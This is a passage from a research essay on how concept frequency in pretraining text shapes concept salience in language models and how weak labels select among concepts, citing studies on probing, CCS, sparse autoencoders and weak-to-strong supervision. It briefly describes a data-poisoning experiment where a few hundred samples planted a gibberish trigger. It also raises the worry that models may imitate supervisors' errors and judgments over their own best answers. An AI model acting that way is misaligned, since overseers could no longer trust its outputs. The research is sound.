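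Individual estimates could still be far off. The forest estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when it worked from Prince William's mother and 131 when it worked from Prince Harry's, but the true figure was 27,094. Estimates of how often two names occur together were barely better than guessing the average, probably because these counts cluster tightly and the average is already a good guess. This is a problem because that count had the strongest correlation with causality.

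Linear relations differ from others in more than frequency. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted the same kind of embedding to OLMo-3-7B. It matched the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for capital cities and 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. They then estimated what the model was likely to output after the neutral prompt "X is known for", and checked how highly the answer to each relation ranked. This ranking uses no information about the relation, but its rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.74 across 28 relations.

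A relation therefore tends to be linear when its answer is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject. Frequent co-occurrence may be what makes it prominent, in which case the two studies describe the same process. The number of possible answers also matters. Embeddings for the gender of a first name, which has two possible answers, did better than expected from the ranking, and those for fathers and mothers, which have hundreds, did worse. Merullo and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain their models on altered corpora, so they did not claim that co-occurrence causes linearity.

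### Count and share

Prevalence can mean a count, such as 1,000 appearances, or a share, such as one appearance per billion tokens. At any point in training the two are proportional, so a single checkpoint can't show which one matters.

Comparing checkpoints can separate the effect of a pair's co-occurrence count from that of its share of the training text. In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold were very likely to be represented linearly, whether they had passed it early or late in training. A pair that reaches 1,000 co-occurrences within 41 billion tokens has nearly 50 times the share of a pair that takes 2 trillion tokens to reach that count. If share were what mattered, relations that passed the threshold early should have been much more likely to be linear than those that passed it late.

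The GPT-J results support the same conclusion. Their co-occurrence counts come from a search tool that Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) built for *What's in My Big Data?*, a survey of ten large corpora. The survey puts the Pile at about 286 billion tokens, so 2,000 co-occurrences are roughly one per 143 million tokens. For OLMo-7B, 1,000 co-occurrences in 2 trillion tokens are one per 2 billion. The two models are similar in size, but their counts differ by a factor of 2 and their shares of the corpus by a factor of 14. Neither measure separates copies from new text, and the survey found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, so a thousand appearances could come from a thousand independent pages or from a few pages repeated many times.

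The best evidence that a source's share of the training text matters comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with five facts such as a birthplace and an employer, and mixed them into web text in different proportions. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% or less of its training text. Accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. When the team kept the share at 20% and trained for 16 times as long, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

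Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so training uses its capacity for whatever lowers the average loss most per unit of storage. If web text lowers the loss more per unit than the biographies do, the biographies get almost no space, however long training continues. How much a stored fact lowers the loss depends on its share of the text, the same frequency that appears in the formula for a concept's value.

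Their theory also predicts how the minimum share changes with model size:

$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $f_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact, $M$ is the model's size, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, and the experiments gave 1.152. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. This fits what Mallen and colleagues found earlier, that larger models answer reliably about less popular subjects but still miss the rarest facts.

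Discarding data can therefore help a model learn more facts. Gu and colleagues threw away half of a set of real Wikipedia biographies but kept biographies at 10% of the training text, so each remaining one appeared twice as often. The model learned four times as many facts. Adding very short versions, with just a name, birth date and occupation, raised the number up to 20 times.

The OLMo results and the biography results are compatible if a model of a given size only ever learns facts above some minimum share of the training data, and the number of times one of those facts has appeared determines how well the model has learned it so far. OLMo-7B has 100 times as many parameters as the model in the biography experiment, so its minimum share should be far lower. Many of the facts that Merullo and colleagues counted may have been above it from the start.

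A model can learn a narrow behavior from very few examples. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which a few hundred samples taught models to produce gibberish in response to a particular cue. Models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters needed about the same number. If the larger model also trained on more text, as larger models usually do, this is evidence that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training text. But this kind of behavior is unusually easy to learn, because the cue is unmistakable, the response is always of the same kind, and ordinary text contains no conflicting examples. The same source notes that a general disposition, such as compassion for animals, may take more data.

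### Facts and skills

A model needs text about Dante to learn where he was born, but it can use worked examples with any numbers to learn how to find the slope of a line. Counting "relevant documents" therefore means counting very different kinds of text in the two cases.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) traced this difference in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much the likelihood of a model's answer would change if a given training document had counted for slightly more. For each model, they estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions.

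For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, while the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from question to question. Many of the influential documents for slope questions showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations. For the larger model, at least one such document was among the top 100 for each of the 20 slope questions.

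These 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, are only a sample of the pretraining data. The models might rely on rare documents with the exact answers that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, since answers to many of the intermediate steps were in the sample and did not rank highly. Their questions were also simple, and a document's influence carried over only between problems of the same type, so the result doesn't show that a model learns a single general reasoning skill.

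Skills also have frequency thresholds. Gu and colleagues replaced the pages about slopes in a mathematics corpus with clean worked examples and varied the share of training text that came from that corpus. As the share increased, small models went from failure to success within a narrow range, much as they had with the biographies. Unlike the biographies, which each teach facts about only one person, the worked examples all contribute to the same skill.

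In the multiplication results of Razeghi and colleagues, GPT-J was much better with common numbers, as if it had learned many products as separate facts. On the decade conversions, it behaved as if it had learned a procedure. The frequency of particular terms can strongly affect one model's performance on a kind of task and barely affect the performance of another model that has learned the general method.

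How often an assistant norm must appear before a model learns it depends on whether the norm is more like a fact or a procedure. If a model learns each kind of refusal separately, as it learns facts, it needs many examples about weapons, many about poisons, and so on. If declining to help with something harmful is closer to a procedure, examples from every subject help the model learn it, and examples from text unrelated to AI might help too.

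### Traits with no string to count

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined models with three architectures at over 1,400 checkpoints. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level behavior: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that the more frequent a token is, the earlier models learn it on average.

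Word counts explain less about how models learn abstractions. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tracks how GPT-2 learns classes of verbs, such as those that take "to" before a recipient, as in "gave the book to her". It compares GPT-2 with a simple learner that represents each verb only by counts of the words around it. In the simple learner, verbs of the same class first become less alike as their individual differences accumulate, and become more alike only later, with no clear distinction between classes. In GPT-2, verbs differ more between classes than within them. GPT-2 seems to learn something about the class as a whole instead of building it up from separately learned verbs.

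*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) finds a similar shift during training. It uses speech addressed to children to measure how well models connect words with tokens that stand for things in the surroundings. In transformers, co-occurrence accounts for early progress, but later improvements do not follow it.

Some concepts may be hard for models for reasons other than rarity. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to each of about 1,200 concepts and a second model work out the rule from the labels. The second model did well on concepts that depend on a local pattern, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Even much larger models seemed likely to fail on concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice". People agreed at least moderately on 76% of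 the concepts that the models struggled with, so most of these were not just vague. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on who is asking and why, so harmfulness may be closer to the concepts tied to identity and social groups.

Merullo and colleagues restricted their main analysis to facts because facts are easier to count. They note that models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". In an appendix they tried eight commonsense relations, such as the color of a fruit's skin, and the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42. They warned that co-occurrence may miss much of the text that teaches these relations, like a passage that explains what historians do without containing the phrase "researching history".

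Occurrences of a norm are even harder to count. A search for "harmless" returns passages about spiders and bacteria. A search for "I can't help with that" returns passages about shop assistants who are too busy to help, and it misses refusals that are worded differently. Researchers could instead count passages where someone declines to assist with something dangerous, but that requires a classifier, and the total depends on the classifier's cutoff.

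If knowing how AI assistants refuse helps predict one token in 10 million, as assumed earlier, a corpus of 2 trillion tokens contains 200,000 such tokens, or 4,000 refusals at 50 such tokens each. OLMo-1B formed linear representations of factual relations at about 4,000 co-occurrences, and OLMo-7B at about 1,000. If norms behave at all like facts, refusals could be thousands of times rarer than opinions and still be common enough for a model to learn. The hypothesis would then have to rest on the concept being less salient than more common ones, rather than absent.

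## Measuring how salient a concept is inside a pretrained model

A model can learn a concept during pretraining and then not use it on a new task. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) begins with a well-known example from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. Yet a version fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another answered that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer." Its answers depended on word overlap rather than grammar. The two sentences share all their words, and "yes" was the right answer for 90% of the fine-tuning examples with that kind of overlap.

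The grammar here was readable, meaning that a classifier could recover it from the activations, but it wasn't salient, because the model instead used another concept that also fit most of the examples. A large model has so many readable concepts that readability can't explain why weak labels elicit some better than others. Testing whether frequent concepts are more salient requires a measure of salience, and researchers have several, which don't always give the same results.

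### Probe accuracy and the number of labels

Most studies start with a probe. Researchers train it on one layer's activations for correctly labeled texts and report its accuracy on new ones.

High accuracy can mislead because the probe itself learns to predict the labels. Voita and Titov (2020) show this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, using about 950,000 words of English text tagged with their correct parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They made a second version in which each distinct word had a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. On the second of three layers in ELMo, an early pretrained model, probes predicted the real tags with 97.5% accuracy and the random ones with 91.9%. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo represents the random tags nearly as well as it represents parts of speech. These probes were small neural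 networks with two hidden layers, which can memorize more than a linear probe can.

The number of labels a probe needs comes closer to measuring salience. By that standard, sentiment was very easy to find in the network that Radford and colleagues trained on reviews. But the number depends on the target accuracy. A probe for one concept might reach 80% after ten labels and never reach 95%, while a probe for another might need a hundred labels to reach 80% and soon after reach 99%.

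### Description length

Voita and Titov combine accuracy and the number of labels in a single figure. Imagine two people who both have the activations, only one of whom has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They repeat this, with larger and larger blocks, until she has sent everything. The total number of bits is the description length:

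$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

Here $t_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first $i$ blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and after seeing 100 of them a probe gives every later label a probability of 90%. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237. If the probe had needed 500 labels to reach 90%, the total would have been about 576 bits. The probe ends up equally accurate in both cases, but the concept was easier to find in the first. In the ELMo experiment, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones took 515, a much clearer difference than the one in accuracy.

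Lovering and colleagues used description length to predict which of two concepts a model adopts in fine-tuning. They call a concept extractable if its description length is short. In each of their datasets, a target concept always gave the right label and a spurious one usually did. For example, the target might be whether a sentence uses "ever" grammatically, and the spurious concept whether it contains a negation. They varied the share of counterexamples (sentences with only the spurious concept) and recorded what share a model needed to get nearly every test sentence right.

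Across 20 such datasets, models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was more extractable relative to its rival. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than its rival, models tended to adopt it even without counterexamples. The ratio of the two description lengths usually predicted the outcome better than either length alone, so a concept's salience may depend on which rival it is compared with.

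This is the best evidence that a measurement made before fine-tuning can predict which concept a model will use afterwards, but Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes the choice. GPT-2 had the weakest correlation of the four transformers they tested, and it is the only one pretrained purely to predict the next token. They also measured description length by retraining the whole model, so the result depends on how quickly the model adapts as well as on what its activations encoded after pretraining. Measuring description length also requires correct labels, which people don't have when they must rely on weak ones.

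### The largest difference between activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a model's activations for a set of texts vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on, along with the share of the total variance that each direction explains. If the first direction separates positive reviews from negative ones, sentiment is the largest difference the model represents among those texts.

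The result depends on the choice of texts. If every text is a film review, topic can't be the largest difference between them, and the largest difference may be trivial, such as whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". A direction can also explain a lot of variance without affecting the model's answers.

Some researchers hoped that label-free methods would reveal what a model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced the best-known attempt, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". After removing the average difference between the two endings, it trains a probe $p$ to minimize

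$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalizes the probe if its probabilities for the two answers don't add up to one, and the second penalizes it if both probabilities are close to one half. The idea was that a model's knowledge would satisfy both conditions, but few other concepts would.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both terms of the loss equally well. For example, a probe could give $x^+$ a probability of 1 and $x^-$ a probability of 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it contains an odd number. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. So the loss can't determine which property the probe learns, and that depends on what is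 easiest to find in the activations.

The team then tested which property that was. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. PCA and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. CCS did the same in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so sentiment could still be read from the model, though it was no longer the most prominent difference.

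The methods were also misled by a more natural distraction. When the prompt included a random opinion from a character named Alice ("Alice thinks it is positive"), they predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In a third experiment, on classifying topics, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, by explaining that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers on companies, while PCA and clustering mostly still predicted the real topic.

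Prompt wording affected the results even without a distraction. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find the most prominent feature, which may not be knowledge. The methods are therefore unreliable for finding out what a model knows, but they can be used to measure salience for a particular prompt and set of texts.

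### Features in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can search for many concepts at once. It is a small network that takes a model's activations $x$ and learns to rebuild them as a sum of a few features chosen from a very long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction in the activations, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. A penalty on feature activity keeps most features at zero on any given token. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active to work out what it represents. One feature might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to errors in code.

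Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They then checked whether 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) had their own features. Common concepts usually did and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that were ever active. About 12 million were active in the largest autoencoder, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens.

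This is the most direct link between frequency and any of these measures. If the concept of an assistant's refusal applies to one token in 10 million, as assumed earlier, the largest autoencoder would be slightly more likely than not to have a feature for it. The smallest, with a threshold near one in a million, would probably not have one.

The threshold depends on the size of the autoencoder, however, so a feature may be missing because of the autoencoder's limits rather than the model's. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. The model can also represent a concept without a dedicated feature, for example by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state" to represent New York City. The autoencoders were trained on data similar to the model's pretraining data, so the team could not tell whether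 a concept's frequency in the autoencoders' data or in the pretraining data mattered. They also found features for deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, but warned against reading much into their existence. A feature's presence shows that the model distinguishes a concept, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would choose that concept over others.

### Examples that fit two rules

Researchers can test which of two rules a model favors by giving it examples that fit both and seeing which one it follows. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, wrote prompts with 16 labeled texts. In one version, every text labeled 1 was a positive film review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for subject. They then tested the model on 1,200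 texts where the rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often it followed each rule.

The base version of GPT-3 nearly always followed sentiment rather than superficial rules. It did so on 98% of the test texts when the alternative was the review's length or final punctuation mark, and on 92% when the alternative was the presence of words in capitals. But it followed sentiment rather than subject on only 56%. We would expect this under the hypothesis, since ordinary text contains many labels for both. A post-trained version followed sentiment rather than subject on 92%, so the features an assistant follows are a poor guide to those its base model follows.

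Toxicity was much less salient. On Civil Comments, a dataset of readers' comments from news sites, base GPT-3 labeled comments by toxicity rather than by a competing feature 46% of the time on average. It showed no clear preference between toxicity and the race, gender or religion mentioned in a comment, and it used length (63% to 37%) and capital letters (68% to 32%) more often than toxicity.

A result near 50% is ambiguous, because a model that follows neither rule and guesses also scores 50%. Guessing may partly explain the toxicity result, because the model still followed toxicity on just 51% of the test texts after Si and colleagues changed half of the examples so that only toxicity fit all the labels. The test also ranks a concept only against the rivals the researchers thought to include, and it can't show where a preference came from. Si and colleagues did not connect GPT-3's preferences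 to its training data.

### Letting the model label the data

Researchers don't have to choose the rival concepts in advance if the base model labels the examples itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with internal coherence maximization, a method that looks for the set of labels that makes most sense to the base model as a whole. For labels $y_i$ on texts $x_i$ in a dataset $D$, the score is

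$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - I(D)$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, labeling everything "true" could score well.

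Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives about eight examples random labels.
2. It picks another example and adds the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. It resolves any contradictions that the new label causes.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

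*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects this search to description length.

The coherence of a set of labels is their joint probability under the model. The paper shows that maximizing this probability is the same as minimizing the labels' description length when the pretrained model encodes them, so the search is an approximate search for the labels that this model can encode in the fewest bits.

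The labels it found were surprisingly good. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a Llama model fine-tuned on them judged solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two assistant answers, the model reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from human annotators. CCS reached only 53% on this task. So a base model can apply some concept close to "helpful and harmless" without being given any labels, though the result doesn't show how much harmlessness contributes to the combined judgment.

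Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method could not solve. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, built pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned it, and asked the model which poem was better. The labels were no better than random guessing.

The sun is a very common subject, and a probe could surely detect the word, but the question about good poems gave no cue for it, because the model's concept of a good poem has little to do with the sun. Frequency alone therefore can't make a concept salient for a task. Pretraining text must also connect the concept to the kind of question asked. For refusals, the relevant count may be how often text connects a dangerous request with declining it, rather than how often it mentions danger or refusal.

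### Distractors in math problems

Label-free methods work well on ordinary benchmarks partly because few other concepts there are salient enough to compete with correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added competing concepts. They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with methods including CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. They also tried a probe trained on correct labels for an easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger.

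Each item in the first test was a GSM8K problem with one correct and one incorrect solution. The team picked one of the two at random and attached a distractor to it, using one kind of distractor per experiment:

- a sentence in the prompt saying that a professor had given that solution's answer
- extra periods, exclamation marks and question marks in the solution
- a solution rewritten in the past or future tense

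None of these was related to which solution was correct, so a method that tracked only correctness would have lost no accuracy. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor's opinion. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

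The accuracy a model loses when a task includes a distractor is thus another measure of salience. But this measure can make the model's choice look more arbitrary than it is. In ordinary text, a professor's answer is good evidence about the right answer, and nothing available to the model indicated that the researchers had assigned the professor's answer at random.

### Competing labels for politics and toxicity

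The next test used texts with two real labels and a prompt about one of them. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political side. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, the answers still matched the political labels better, except those from methods that combined many PCA directions.

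Correctness may have lost partly because it was harder to judge, not only because it was less salient. A model with 8 billion parameters can often recognize which side a statement comes from, but it may not know whether the budget figure in it is right. Even so, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that political leaning also affected a separate test with the 70-billion-parameter version. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct, although the questions had no objective answer.

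On Civil Comments, the competing concepts were toxicity and sexual explicitness. The methods did well when the prompt asked about toxicity. When it asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as or better than the explicitness labels. Combining many PCA directions, which had helped on LIAR, did not help here.

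Toxicity, a safety-related concept, was salient enough in this test to override the instructions. That counts against any version of the hypothesis in which capability concepts are salient and safety concepts aren't. It is still compatible with the first two premises, because ordinary text has long contained implicit labels for toxicity, such as angry replies to insults. A concept's salience may depend on how much implicit labeling it gets, regardless of whether it concerns capability or safety.

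Other safety concepts may be less prominent. Canavan and colleagues also asked models to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Label-free methods did poorly even when the training set contained equal numbers of each. The team attributes this partly to salient features such as answer length. Recognizing malicious commands also requires working out what they are for, unlike recognizing insults, which are visible in the words themselves. To refuse a dangerous request, a model must go from recognizing harm to declining to help, and none of these experiments measured how salient that step is.

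The toxicity result also seems to conflict with that of Si and colleagues, who used the same collection of comments. They used an older base GPT-3 model and labeled comments only with zeros and ones, and the features that competed most strongly with toxicity were length and capital letters. Canavan and colleagues used a newer model, named the concept in the prompt, and tested toxicity against sexual explicitness. A model can favor toxicity over some features but not others, so both results can be right. Canavan and colleagues also inferred salience from which concept the model favored, so their test can't independently explain why the model favored it. They also did not fine-tune on weak labels, which might push a model toward the less salient concept.

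### Two measures, two rankings

Measures of salience can disagree even about the same model and the same text. In the ELMo experiment, Voita and Titov also tested the lowest layer, where a word has the same activations in every sentence. A probe can eventually memorize a random tag for each word, because the tag never changes. A word's real part of speech can change between sentences ("a run", "to run"), which limits the probe's accuracy, but similar words tend to share a tag, so the probe needs fewer examples to learn the pattern. As a result, the random tags are easier to read from the activations than the real ones when measured by accuracy, but harder when measured by description length, where shorter means easier.

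| Label on each word | Probe accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Real part of speech | 93.7% | 173 kilobits |
| Random tag | 96.3% | 302 kilobits |

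## How weak labels select one concept among several

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 assistant answers as harmful or harmless and gets 20 of them wrong. A student model could fit these labels by recognizing harm, which is the intended concept, by recognizing upsetting words, if those misled the supervisor, or by predicting the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. If the student already represents all three concepts, fine-tuning on the labels only affects which one it uses.

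### A Bayesian model of the choice

Bayes' rule gives a simple model of the choice between the intended concept and a rival. The prior odds stand for how much more salient the intended concept is before fine-tuning. Assume that each label disagrees with the correct concept with probability $e$, independently of the other labels. A concept that agrees with $k$ of $n$ labels then gives the whole set a probability of $(1-e)^k e^{n-k}$. Dividing the intended concept's probability by the rival's and taking logarithms gives

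$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + (k_{\text{intended}} - k_{\text{rival}})\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

If $e$ is 0.2, then $(1-e)/e$ is 4, so each extra agreement multiplies a concept's odds by four. In the example, the intended concept matches 80 of the 100 labels. Suppose the rival based on upsetting words shares some of the supervisor's mistakes and matches 85. The intended concept is then five agreements behind, which divides its odds by $4^5$, or 1,024, so it ends up more probable than the rival only if it started out more than about 1,000 times as probable. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, it is 50 agreements behind and needs prior odds above $4^{50}$, which is larger than any plausible difference in salience.

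A student that predicts the supervisor perfectly matches every label, so the intended concept falls behind even faster:

| Number of labels | Prior odds needed against a rival that matches 85% | Prior odds needed against exact imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| 100 | about 1,000 to 1 | about 1 trillion to 1 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{30}$ to 1 | about $10^{120}$ to 1 |

Salience therefore helps most when there are few labels or when training stops early. Against the 85% rival, making the intended concept 1,000 times as salient has the same effect as only about 100 more labels. In the earlier example with assumed figures, knowing a text's sentiment saved 5,000 times as many bits as knowing how assistants refuse. If prior odds were proportional to bits saved, that advantage would equal the effect of about 120 labels.

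The result is very different when the supervisor's mistakes are random. A rival concept that disagrees with the intended one on 10% of the examples then matches only about 74% of the labels. After 100 labels, the intended concept has matched about six more than the rival, which multiplies its odds by about 4,000, and more labels raise the odds further. The result depends on whether the student represents anything that predicts the supervisor's mistakes.

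The assumed error rate $e$ also matters. A deficit of five agreements divides the odds by about 8 if $e$ is 0.4, but by nearly 10 billion if $e$ is 0.01. A student that treats the labels as almost always right therefore shifts away from the intended concept at a much smaller deficit. The auxiliary confidence loss counteracts this by giving the weak labels less weight.

Taken literally, the model predicts far more imitation of the supervisor than experiments show. Yao and colleagues used 4,000 weak labels for each task. If 20% of them were wrong, exact imitation would match 800 more labels than the correct answers would, yet students in such experiments still outperform their supervisors. Either the students don't already have a concept of what their supervisor would say, or gradient training doesn't add up evidence in this way.

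### Where gradient training departs from the model

The model picks one concept from a fixed list, but gradient training can blend two concepts, learn one with exceptions, or form a new one. Gradient training also changes the weights in small steps, so a concept that is easy to reach can determine the student's answers for a while even if another fits the labels better. Real labels also aren't independent, so a hundred near-identical answers provide much less evidence than a hundred different ones.

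Evidence may also accumulate more slowly than the formula implies. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar equation to models that learn from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions answered as a particular character would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely it was to answer a new question in character. In their equation, the evidence from $N$ examples grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$. Its predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

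If $\alpha$ were 0.5, 1,000 labels would provide only about 3.2 times as much evidence as 100. Against the 85% rival, the intended concept would then need prior odds of about 3 billion to 1, rather than $10^{30}$ to 1, so salience would matter for longer. Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the learning curve by pushing the model's activations toward the character, which had the same effect as changing the prior odds. Their main tests used a post-trained model, and evidence may accumulate differently in fine-tuning than in a prompt.

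### Imitation of the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues found signs that students imitated their supervisors on language tasks, chess and reward modeling. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is always right agrees with it 70% of the time. In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have shared some of its mistakes.

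When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all of the training data once. It can't have been memorizing individual examples, so it was probably learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at peak accuracy instead of training to the end raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modeling. The team needed correct labels to find the peak, so a real supervisor couldn't do the same.

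Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. Web text contains almost nothing about what a small language model would get wrong, so a student has to learn the pattern of errors from the labels. This difficulty would explain why students do better than the Bayesian model predicts.

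They then tested what happens when the student can easily imitate its supervisor. They took a model's activations on a set of science questions, gave the supervisor only some of the features and gave the student all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it did little better than its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to the supervisor's own, the student averaged out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, so it was about as accurate as the original supervisor.

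In the most extreme version, the team gave the supervisor's answer in every prompt, so the student only had to copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Even the confidence loss, which is designed to resist imitation, mostly failed when the rival concept was very salient and matched every label.

Burns and colleagues worry that future models might learn to predict their human supervisors' judgments instead of giving their own best answers. A model trained on human writing has learned a great deal about what people think and say, including where they go wrong. The student models in their experiments had no comparable knowledge of their supervisors, so the results may make weak supervision look more effective than it will be.

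The hypothesis about pretraining text makes this worry more serious. If frequent implicit labels make a concept salient, then "what a typical person would say" must be one of a language model's most salient concepts. When people label answers for harmlessness, the main competing concept is "what people tend to object to", and ordinary text has far more implicit labels for that than for how an AI assistant should behave. More text about harmlessness would help only if it made the intended concept more salient relative to that competing concept.

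### Attempts to raise salience

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the intended concept more salient before training on weak labels, an idea they took from the sentiment neuron. For reward modeling, they first gave the model extra next-token training on dialogues without their ratings, including the answers that raters had ranked worst. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to between 30 and 40%, comparable to the results on language tasks and chess.

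Of the original experiments, this one comes closest to changing the text and measuring the effect on elicitation. But the dialogues differ from web pages in format, tone and subject, and the result doesn't show which concept became more salient. Some answers may also have come from people or from stronger models, in which case the student could have learned from the text what good answers look like.

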